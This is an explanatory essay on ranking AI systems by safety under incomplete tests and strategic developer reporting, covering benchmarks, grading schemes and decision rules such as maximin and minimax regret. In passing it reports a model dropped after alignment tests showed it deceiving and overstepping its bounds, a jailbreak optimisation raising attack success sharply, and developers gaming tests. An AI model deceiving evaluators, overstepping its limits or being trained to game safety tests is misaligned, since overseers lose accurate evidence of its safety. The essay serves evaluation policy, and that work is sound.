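# How to rank AI systems by safety when the tests are incomplete and developers report strategically

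## The regulator's problem, with a worked example

Developers and public bodies test AI systems for safety much as they test them for ability. They give the system a fixed set of prompts or tasks, and a scorer, often another AI model, marks each response as safe or unsafe. The system's failure rate is the share of trials on which it behaves unsafely. A regulator with a collection of such tests, called a test suite, will naturally want to rank the systems from safest to least safe. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes an existing public example, the Systemic Risk Index, a website that grades 18 AI models from F- to A+ based on 19 safety benchmarks.

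The ranking is hard to trust because the tests cover only some of the hazards that matter, and the companies that want a high place supply much of the evidence.

### Who knows what

"Regulator" here means whoever ranks or approves systems, either a public authority or an independent evaluator. The developer is the company that builds a system. It knows more about the system than the regulator does and gains from a higher rank. Buyers, investors and journalists act on whatever order the regulator publishes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes this wider group and notes that regulators cannot observe a system's capabilities directly. They work from public scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and the press.

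The developer has the training data, the system's internal parameters and the results of its own tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that trade-secret law often keeps these from a regulator, who then has to infer safety from how the system responds. One example of this imbalance came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It deceived more readily than its predecessors and was more inclined to overstep its bounds to get a task done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected to who had made it, since OpenAI held the results and, apparently alone, decided what to do about them.

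In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator and a developer who each know only some of the things a system should be tested on, and can run only some of the tests they know about. Their model mainly concerns capability, but they count safety among the things a benchmark may leave out. A hazard can be missing from the regulator's test suite because only the developer has noticed it, because nobody has, or because everyone knows about it but no one has managed to build the test.

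### What a ranking is for

A public body might use a ranking to choose which system to buy, to decide who may enter the market, or to decide whom to scrutinise first. It might also just publish the ranking and leave customers and the press to draw conclusions. Safety scores already feed into most of these decisions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) lists several things that benchmark scores shape, including pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model). *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds the recommendations of independent auditors and risk assessment under the EU's AI Act. Governments are also building their own tests. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had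 started on one.

A mistake does more harm in some of these uses than in others. An unsafe system ranked near the top goes uninspected for a while if the regulator uses the ranking to decide where to send its inspectors, but it goes on sale if the ranking determines market access. When the regulator publishes grades, readers also take in a grade more easily than its limits. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their website, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

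Developers will work harder for a high rank when more depends on it. The evidence for this comes from capability leaderboards rather than safety tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work in which leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, and Dave and colleagues argue that investors fund high scorers, which makes a high score even more valuable.

### Three faults in a test suite

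Suppose for the moment that every developer is perfectly honest. The regulator can still get the order wrong.

One reason is sampling noise. A test estimates a failure rate from a limited number of trials, and Singh, Rodemann and colleagues note that a model which fails on one sample may pass on another. If the true rate is p and the regulator runs n independent trials, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.2 percentage points for a true rate of 5% and 100 trials. A system with a true rate of 5% will show two failures or fewer in 100 trials about 12% of the time, while a system with a true rate of 2% will show three or more about 32% of the time. The safer system can therefore rank below the less safe one. More trials help, but the regulator needs four times as many to halve the error.

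Benchmark builders rarely report this uncertainty. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied wholly or mainly on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Capability benchmarks have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

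A test can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure, in which case more trials only make the wrong number more precise. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the prompts of five safety benchmarks, collected one answer to each prompt from each of 13 open models, and ran every answer through all five benchmarks' scorers. On the prompts of a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four marked roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the scorer with the strictest definition of unsafe requires specific harmful detail.

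The change in level differs between systems, so it affects their ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, because it barely distinguished between models, and compared the rankings from the remaining combinations of prompts and scorers. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. The top and bottom of the ranking were probably easier to determine than they would be in a real market, since the set included three models whose makers had deliberately removed their tendency to refuse. A regulator would most need help with the middle of the ranking, where the choice of scorer and prompts strongly affected the order.

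*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, but correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, are often near zero or negative. "Refusal" may cover several different things, so the paper cautions that low correlations don't necessarily mean the tests were badly built. If so, a regulator who picks one refusal test is choosing one of those things, perhaps without knowing which.

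The remaining fault is the coverage gap, which consists of important hazards that no test in the suite measures. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of their 210 benchmarks test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. The regulator can't learn about a hazard it has no test for by running more trials or using a better scorer.

### Four strategic moves

Now suppose the developers report strategically, meaning they choose what to test, submit, disclose or withhold in order to rank higher. Strategic reporting takes four main forms.

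The simplest form of strategic reporting is withholding, where a developer has a result and doesn't report it. Outsiders can't easily tell this apart from never having run the test. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine leading Chinese companies. The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 releases, and no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested many of these 813 privately, but outsiders can't tell how many or what the results were.

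Developers have a motive to disclose selectively, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges, but they also leave blanks through neglect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 release reports from developers for results on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found the reporting sparse. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped with product adoption or legal compliance, so blanks follow incentives even when nobody is hiding a bad result.

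A developer can also submit many variants of a system and keep the best score. A known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a capability leaderboard on which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before releasing Llama 4. The same tactic would work on a safety test, because it exploits sampling noise. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent trials on each of 27 variants, all with a true failure rate of 5%. Any single variant has about a 4% chance of failing at most once. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 64%, in which case the developer can report a failure rate of 1% or less for a variant that is no safer than the others.

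Preparing for the test covers two practices. In the cruder one, the developer deliberately includes the test's own material in the system's training. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calls this benchmark-specific training, and it is gaming in the strict sense if the score rises without a matching gain in what the test is meant to measure. Truong and colleagues describe a subtler practice that requires no leaked questions, in which a developer knows which tasks the evaluator will use and narrows the system's training to those. The system may really get better at them, but everything else gets less attention than it otherwise would, and a regulator who reads only the scores will see an improvement.

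The last strategy is false reporting, in which the developer states a figure that its own results contradict or submits a different system from the one it sells. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues assume in their theory that a developer who is asked directly about its system may misreport if that brings a better outcome. Leaderboard rules can leave room for submitting a different system. Singh, Nan and colleagues observe that Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its public board was the one available to customers. This is a gap in the rules and doesn't by itself show that anyone lied. A ban on lying would leave most of the regulator's problem in place, because a developer can withhold, select and prepare without publishing a false number.

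### Three systems, four hazards

A hypothetical regulator wants to rank three systems, A, B and C. It cares about four hazards but has tests for only three.

| System | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 | Hazard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 10% | no test exists |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | no test exists |
| C | 2% | 3% | not reported | no test exists |

The regulator also knows that any rate missing from the table is between 0 and 20%. We chose this range for the example, and a different one could change some of the conclusions. For now, we assume the reported figures are exact, with no sampling noise and no gaming.

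A is safer than B on hazards 1 and 2, by four points each, and B is safer than A on hazard 3, by five. Which system is safer overall depends on how much harm each hazard does, but a failure rate measures only how often a system fails. If hazard 1 is abusive language and hazard 3 is help with making a nerve agent, most people would want B, but they would want A if those two hazards were swapped.

C does better than B and slightly worse than A on both hazards it reports. Its overall rank therefore depends on its unreported failure rate on hazard 3. If that rate is 0%, C is the safest of the three on that hazard. If it is 20%, C fails twice as often as A and four times as often as B.

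Ignoring hazard 4, for which none of the systems has a result, would be harmless only if the three true rates were about equal, and the regulator has no grounds for thinking they are. They could differ by as much as 20 points, while the largest gap between any two reported figures for the same hazard is five points.

The problem is harder if we stop assuming the figures are clean. The regulator can't tell from the table whether A's two rates of 1% reflect careful engineering or months of training aimed at exactly those two tests. It also can't tell whether C's developer skipped the test for hazard 3 because it was expensive, or ran it and left out a bad result.

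### Five views and four questions

The regulator could combine all the results into one score and rank the systems by that. It could instead rank them by their worst possible outcomes, or by regret, meaning how far a choice might fall short of the best one available. A more cautious regulator would rank two systems only when every reasonable weighting of the hazards gives the same order. The regulator could also change how it gives the tests, for instance by keeping their content private, so that developers no longer benefit from gaming them. Or it could set a standard and license the systems that meet it, without ranking them.

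People who favour different answers tend to disagree about how much the existing safety tests miss, what a missing result (such as C's on hazard 3) should count for, how far developers can raise their scores without making their systems safer, and what a regulator can check for itself and at what cost.

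## First view: combine all test results into one score

A regulator that has to buy one of several systems, or decide which to inspect first, has to rank them. People who favour a single score argue that, because the regulator wants to reduce harm, it should estimate how much harm to expect from each system and rank the systems by that estimate.

### The argument from expected harm

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. With several hazards, the regulator does this for each one and adds up the results:

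expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here pₖ is the probability that the system behaves unsafely when hazard k comes up, and the severity sₖ is the harm that would result over a period such as a year if it behaved unsafely every time. Severity therefore depends on both how often the hazard comes up and how bad each failure is.

The regulator doesn't know pₖ, but it has a failure rate from a test. If it puts the failure rates into the formula and divides by the sum of the severities, it gets a weighted average in which hazard k has the weight wₖ = sₖ/(s₁ + … + sₙ). Dividing every system's total by the same number doesn't change the systems' order, so the weighted average gives the same ranking as estimated expected harm.

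Test prompts are usually nastier than ordinary requests, so failure rates in tests and in use will differ. If a test exaggerates every system's real failure rate by the same factor, the regulator can adjust the test's weight to account for this. That correction doesn't work if one developer has prepared for the test and the others haven't.

The general case for averaging comes from expected-utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some measure of utility. One condition, completeness, requires being able to compare any two options, and a regulator may doubt that it can. The theorem also doesn't show that harms from different hazards add up, though this is often a reasonable further assumption.

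Supporters have a sharp answer to a regulator who would rather not choose weights. In the example from the previous section, A is four points better than B on hazards 1 and 2 and five points worse on hazard 3. A therefore has the lower weighted average when 4w₁ + 4w₂ is greater than 5w₃, or, if the three weights sum to 1, when w₃ is below 4/9. A regulator who buys A while professing no opinion on weights has made the same choice as one who gives hazard 3 less than 4/9 of the total. Stating the weights at least lets other people argue with them. (A regulator who consistently follows some other rule, such as avoiding the worst case, can reject this reading of its choice.)

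With equal weights and only the reported results, the averages are:

| System | Calculation | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| C | (2 + 3)/2 | 2.5% |
| A | (1 + 1 + 10)/3 | 4% |
| B | (5 + 5 + 5)/3 | 5% |

C comes first even though its result for hazard 3 is missing. Leaving out that result has the same effect as assuming that C fails 2.5% of the time on hazard 3, which nobody has shown. If the true rate is above 7%, C falls behind A, and above 10% it falls behind B as well. A's developer could also have lowered its average to 1% and taken first place by not reporting hazard 3. A regulator who wants a single score therefore needs a separate rule for filling in missing results.

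### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. It covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons) and five are non-physical (intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy). The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context.

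The official test consists of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers a misleading excuse. A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the standard. MLCommons then divides the percentage of violating responses by the percentage for a reference system. For the reference, it takes the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores.

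| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Each system gets a grade for each hazard and a top-level grade for all its responses. Ghosh and colleagues want the top-level grade to help non-technical users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system or permit its use. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good with the company's output filter on, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model.

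The safety test has since changed more in the languages it covers than in its method. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported the addition of French, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* now also lists Chinese and a total of 109 models tested. In mid-2026, MLCommons still described the safety test as version 1.0, with the same grading scale, and had a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a system's safeguards). In February, MLCommons (2026) announced plans to condense the results into a risk label for purchasing and corporate governance. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, whose systems are among those with published grades.

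Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. The test uses single prompts with no follow-up conversation. It leaves out hazards such as bias, as well as expert attackers, who would get unsafe answers much more often. In a preliminary study they describe, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. The AI models that mark the responses also make mistakes, and the resulting margin of error can span more than one grade.

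### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks companies rather than AI systems. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into one score per company.

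| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

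The current harms domain includes safety benchmark results, privacy, past incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta in this domain but lower overall, because Meta does better on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A regulator choosing a system to buy might care more about the current harms grade, while one worried about what a company will build next might prefer the overall grade.

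The letters also hide some differences and exaggerate others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a C although 0.27 points separate them, while OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. (One passage of the report actually gives it a C+.)

### Where the weights come from

Each of AILuminate's twelve categories supplies a twelfth of the responses, so each counts for a twelfth of the overall percentage. A response that gives financial advice without a disclaimer counts as much as one that helps someone make nerve gas. Ghosh and colleagues say they didn't develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm. The overall percentage is an average of failure rates, so a regulator who wanted to estimate expected harm would have to add severities.

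The Future of Life Institute gives each domain a sixth of the total score. It lets each expert decide the weighting within a domain and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much a company's benchmark results counted relative to, say, its military contracts. Supporters of a single score complain about hidden weighting, but this single score has it too. The result also depends on which experts are chosen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them have significant concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

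Nobody has a good estimate of how much worse a nerve agent is than a thousand abusive messages, and people's answers could differ by several orders of magnitude. Supporters can reply that the regulator often doesn't need a precise figure. If hazards 1 and 2 are equally severe, B has a lower expected harm than A whenever hazard 3 is more than 1.6 times as severe as either of them. A regulator who believes that hazard 3 is between ten and ten thousand times as severe can choose B without narrowing that range. Similarly, changing the weights of the domains in the Index wouldn't reverse the overall order of the top three companies, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's.

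That reply works less well further down the table, where xAI does better than Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks but worse on current harms and governance. The regulator then has to either defend its weights or decline to rank the two companies.

### When one hazard makes up for another

An average lets a good result on one hazard cancel a bad one on another. Suppose a system fails on 60 of AILuminate's 1,000 weapons prompts and on none of the other prompts. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the reference system's overall failure rate is 1%, this system gets a grade of Very Good despite failing on 6% of the weapons prompts.

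Supporters would say that the problem here is the equal weights. If the weights reflect harm, the regulator should want good results on some hazards to offset bad results on others. Suppose A's advantage on hazards 1 and 2 prevents more injuries than its weakness on hazard 3 causes. A regulator who chose B for its more even results would then be accepting extra injuries.

I think this is right when harm rises in proportion to the failure rate, but sometimes it doesn't. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can ask more than once. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. After ten attempts, that is about 65% for a system with A's failure rate of 10% and 40% for one with B's rate of 5%. After 50 attempts, it is over 99% and about 92%. B fails half as often on a single attempt but offers little more protection against a persistent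 user. The regulator can use these probabilities in the formula instead of the failure rates, but it has to estimate how many times an attacker will try.

As a cruder remedy, the regulator could cap the grade at middling for any system that fails more than 8% of the time on any hazard. A would then lose its advantage over B, because it fails 10% of the time on hazard 3. The idea comes from rules that judge systems by their worst result. A cap guards against badly chosen weights, but it treats failure rates of 7.9% and 8.1% very differently. It must also apply to missing results, or C's developer will avoid it by not reporting them.

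The regulator can also publish a grade for each hazard, as MLCommons does. In the weapons case, the system would get Poor for weapons if the reference failed on 2% or fewer of the weapons prompts. This helps buyers who look at the detail. But MLCommons offers the top-level grade for people who want a quick answer, and they are the least likely to check the grades for each hazard.

### Relative and absolute grades

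Apart from Excellent, AILuminate's grades compare a system with others on the market. MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is "risk free". Because of how MLCommons defines the reference that systems are compared against, at least two accessible systems will always get Good or better, however unsafe the whole field is. An unchanged system can also drop from Good to Fair, for example if it fails 2% of the time and the reference's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%.

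MLCommons divides all the overall scores by the same number, so their order doesn't change. A relative grade is therefore good enough for choosing between systems but a poor basis for deciding whether any of them should be on sale. The Future of Life Institute instead asks its experts to grade companies against absolute standards, and the best company got a C+.

MLCommons tunes its AI markers to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that relative grades largely offset this bias because it affects the reference system too. But some of the bias remains. Suppose a system truly fails 1% of the time and the reference 2.5%, which would earn the system a Very Good. If the markers also flag 2% of safe responses, the observed rates are about 3% and 4.5%, and the system gets only a Good. A regulator could publish the raw percentage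 with its margin of error next to the grade, and set fixed thresholds like the one for Excellent wherever it has to approve systems.

### Why the winner looks safer than it is

The last difficulty arises even with perfect weights and honest developers. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the option that ranks first is likely to be one whose errors happened to be favourable.

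If three options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and published new figures. With true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.54 too high, not 0.22, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

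The same thing happens with failure rates. If three systems each have a true rate of 5% and the regulator runs 100 trials on each, the lowest of the three results will average about 3.2%. With 30 such systems, the lowest will average about 1.2%. A regulator who only wants a ranking may not mind, but one who takes the winner's score at face value will badly overestimate that system's safety.

More trials reduce the effect of chance. If AILuminate's 12,000 prompts were independent, the standard error on an overall rate of 1% would be less than 0.1 percentage points. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts, it would be about 0.3 points. Chance therefore affects hazard-level grades more than the top-level grade.

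Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The regulator starts from the failure rate it expects of a typical system and moves only part of the way towards the test result, less far when the test is noisy. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose systems of this kind have true failure rates that average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One system fails 2% of 100 trials and another fails 2.5% of 400. Shrinkage moves the first estimate to about 3.6% and the second to about 3.1%, so the second system now ranks first because its slightly worse score is based on four times as many trials.

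The regulator needs a way to set the starting average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and the spread from the group of options being compared. This is reasonable when the regulator has tested many similar systems. With only three systems, or with a new kind of system, the starting average is closer to a guess, and a developer whose good score was lowered because of its competitors' results will probably object on those grounds.

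Shrinkage corrects only for chance, so it also doesn't correct a failure rate that is low because the developer trained the system on the test prompts.

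## Second view: rank by the worst case or by regret

A weighted average needs a failure rate for every hazard, but the regulator knows only that C's rate on hazard 3 is between 0 and 20%. A regulator that had tested many similar systems could estimate the missing rate from theirs. Without such records, it could only guess how likely a rate of 3% is compared with 15%. Economists call it ambiguity when a decision-maker can list what might be true but can't say how likely each possibility is.

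Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out the standard framework in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, though they study whether AI will outdo people at handling missing data and don't rank AI systems. The decision-maker has a set of options and a set S of possible states of the world. They measure welfare, but harm is more convenient here, so let h(i, s) be the harm that option i does in state s. In the running example, the options are the three systems and the state is C's true failure rate on hazard 3. With equal weights on the three tested hazards, harm is the average failure rate, which is 4% for A, 5% for B and between 1.67% and 8.33% for C.

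Nearly everyone accepts the first step, which is to drop any option that another option beats in every possible state. That rules out B for first place, since A's average is lower than B's whatever C's missing rate is. Choosing between A and C is harder, and Dominitz and Manski find no consensus on how to do it.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean a system's worst hazard. B's highest failure rate is 5%, A's is 10% and C's could be as high as 20%, so B ranks first and C last. The term can also mean the worst value an unknown result might take. The regulator then still averages over the hazards, but assumes 20% for C's unknown result. The averages are 4% for A, 5% for B and 8.3% for C, so A ranks first.

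A regulator can adopt either meaning without the other. Judging by the worst hazard assumes that a good result on one hazard can't make up for a bad one on another, and it separates A from B even though the regulator has all their results. Filling a blank with the worst value is a way to handle a result the regulator doesn't have.

The regulator still has to choose weights when ranking systems by their worst hazard. Yu and colleagues point out that two hazards with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm, partly because users raise some of them more often. If a system refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist content, it fails equally often on both, but users' expected exposure differs by an order of magnitude after adjusting for how often each kind of request comes up. The regulator therefore has to compare severity times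 failure rate. If hazards 1 and 2 are equally severe, B comes out ahead on this measure whenever hazard 3 is more than half as severe as they are. Under expected harm, hazard 3 had to be more than 1.6 times as severe.

The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built has a worst-case setting that takes a system's lowest score on each test item across several test conditions, then averages these minimums. Passing an item under one condition therefore can't make up for failing it under another, although high scores on some items can still make up for low scores on others.

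### Maximin

The rule that fills blanks with their worst value goes back to Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*. He considered someone who must act on limited data without knowing which probability distribution produced it, and studied the choice whose greatest possible risk is smallest. In the notation above, the regulator chooses the system i that minimises

max h(i, s) over all states s in S.

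The worst-case rule is called minimax when applied to losses and maximin when applied to benefits. Wald defended it only briefly, saying that it seems reasonable in general when the decision-maker has no prior probabilities. He also described the problem as a game against Nature, though he admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk.

That admission matters less in safety regulation, which is probably the best argument for maximin there. A developer, not nature, left C's result blank, and that developer gains from a higher rank and may well know the missing figure. If the regulator counts every blank as 20%, a developer whose true rate is below 20% can only worsen its score by leaving one. When the regulator averaged only the reported results, A's developer could take first place by withholding its 10% on hazard 3. Under maximin, withholding that result would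 raise A's average from 4% to 7.3% and drop it behind B.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses a similar default for rating benchmarks. It lists ways a user might misread a benchmark's results, initially assumes that each is certain to happen, and lowers the likelihood only if the benchmark's makers have done something about it. Both schemes put the burden of proof on whoever is best placed to supply the evidence.

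Maximin is also less pessimistic than it sounds. Wald showed that, under general conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice for someone with particular prior beliefs, which he called the least favourable. In the example, a regulator that picks A is choosing as if it expected C's missing rate to be at least 7%, the point at which C's average reaches A's, but it doesn't have to believe that the rate is 20%.

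### A set of probabilities

Regulators are rarely completely ignorant. A regulator might be unable to name the probability that C is hiding something terrible but still be confident that it is below a half. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, journal version 1989) extended Wald's idea to such cases.

They begin with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball are typically indifferent between red and black in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both have to be less likely than a half in the second urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has a whole set of probability distributions in mind and values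 each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. For a bet f, a utility function u and a closed, convex set Π of distributions, the value is

J(f) = min E_P[u(f)] over all P in Π.

They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if using this formula. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. A mixture can be a hedge, since an equal mix of a bet on red and a bet on black in the unknown urn gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

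For the regulator, suppose that C's missing rate is either 2% or 20%, and that the probability of 20% is somewhere between zero and q. Under the least favourable distribution, that probability is q, so the expected missing rate is (2 + 18q)%. If q is 10%, C's average is at most 2.9% and C ranks first. If q is 50%, its average could be 5.3% and C ranks last. C ranks above A when q is below about 28%.

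The formula gives ordinary expected utility if Π contains one distribution and Wald's rule if it contains every distribution. A smaller set means the regulator thinks it knows more. Statisticians call such a set a credal set, a term also used in proposals for licensing. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects these sets to incomplete preferences, where one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution.

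### Minimax regret

Savage thought Wald's maximin rule was untenable when applied directly to outcomes (*The Foundations of Statistics*, 1972; first published in 1954). In his example, a man has a ladder that may be defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Under maximin, he throws the ladder away.

Suppose he can first run a free test that is right 99% of the time. If the ladder is defective and he follows the test, he expects to lose 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09. He would lose only 1 by always throwing the ladder away, so under maximin he ignores the test, however strong its evidence that the ladder is sound. A regulator using maximin to choose between an established system and a promising newcomer could likewise end up ignoring any test that is sometimes wrong.

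Savage proposed judging each option by how far it falls short of the best option in the same state. He called this shortfall "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional, but "regret" is the word that stuck. In terms of harm, the regulator chooses the system i that minimises

max [h(i, s) − min h(j, s) over all systems j] over all states s in S.

If the ladder is defective, even the best choice loses 1, so following the test has a regret of only 0.09. If the ladder is sound, following the test has a regret of 0.02, while always throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2. Someone who minimises their maximum regret therefore follows the test.

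For the three systems, with equal weights and a ceiling of 20% on the missing rate, the figures in percentage points are:

| System | Average if C's missing rate is 0% | Average if it is 20% | Regret at 0% | Regret at 20% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |
| C | 1.67 | 8.33 | 0 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

We only need to check the two ends of C's range to find each system's maximum regret, because regret is largest for A and B when C turns out to be very safe, and for C when it turns out to be very unsafe. Ranking by maximum regret gives the order A, B, C, the same as maximin.

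Savage's best argument for the rule is that it provides a guarantee. A regulator who picks A gives up at most 2.33 points compared with the best available choice, whereas one who picks C could give up as much as 4.33. The argument is strongest when the guaranteed figure is small and the alternatives could go badly wrong. The rule also counts the loss from rejecting a system that was actually safe, which maximin leaves out.

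A regulator that can divide its choice between systems can lower its maximum regret further. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a result of Manski's about choosing between two medical treatments when some outcomes are missing. The minimax-regret rule gives everybody the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possible value of the missing data. Otherwise it splits people between the two. A public body buying for many offices could put 35% of them on C and 65% on A, lowering its maximum regret to about 1.5 points. Splitting doesn't help a regulator that has to publish a ranking.

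Regret can also handle uncertainty about the weights. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) applies worst-case regret to buyers who don't know exactly how to trade quality against cost. It doesn't deal with safety, but a regulator could apply the same method to severities. Suppose the regulator doesn't know hazard 3's share of the total weight. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, A's maximum regret is 5 points and B's is 4, so B ranks first. If the regulator can narrow the share to between 20% and 60%, A's maximum regret falls to 1.4 points and B's to 2.2, so A ranks first.

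The same calculation shows how much harm an unreliable scorer could do. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines the largest regret that could result from choosing whatever an imperfect evaluator scores highest, given how well its scores agree with reality. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI model marking the responses is right 96% of the time for every system. In the worst case, it misses some failures by a system with a true failure rate of 9%, wrongly flags safe responses by one with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives both a measured rate of 5%. A regulator that breaks the tie the wrong way then chooses a system whose failure rate is eight percentage points higher.

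### Where the ceiling comes from

The 20% ceiling was an assumption, and without it the regulator knows much less. If hazards with no result carry a share m of the total weight, and their failure rates can be anything from 0 to 100%, the true average lies in an interval of width m. Manski showed this in the 1980s for surveys in which some people don't answer. C has no result for a third of the weight, so its average could be anywhere from 1.67% to 35%. Running more trials on hazards 1 and 2 wouldn't narrow that interval.

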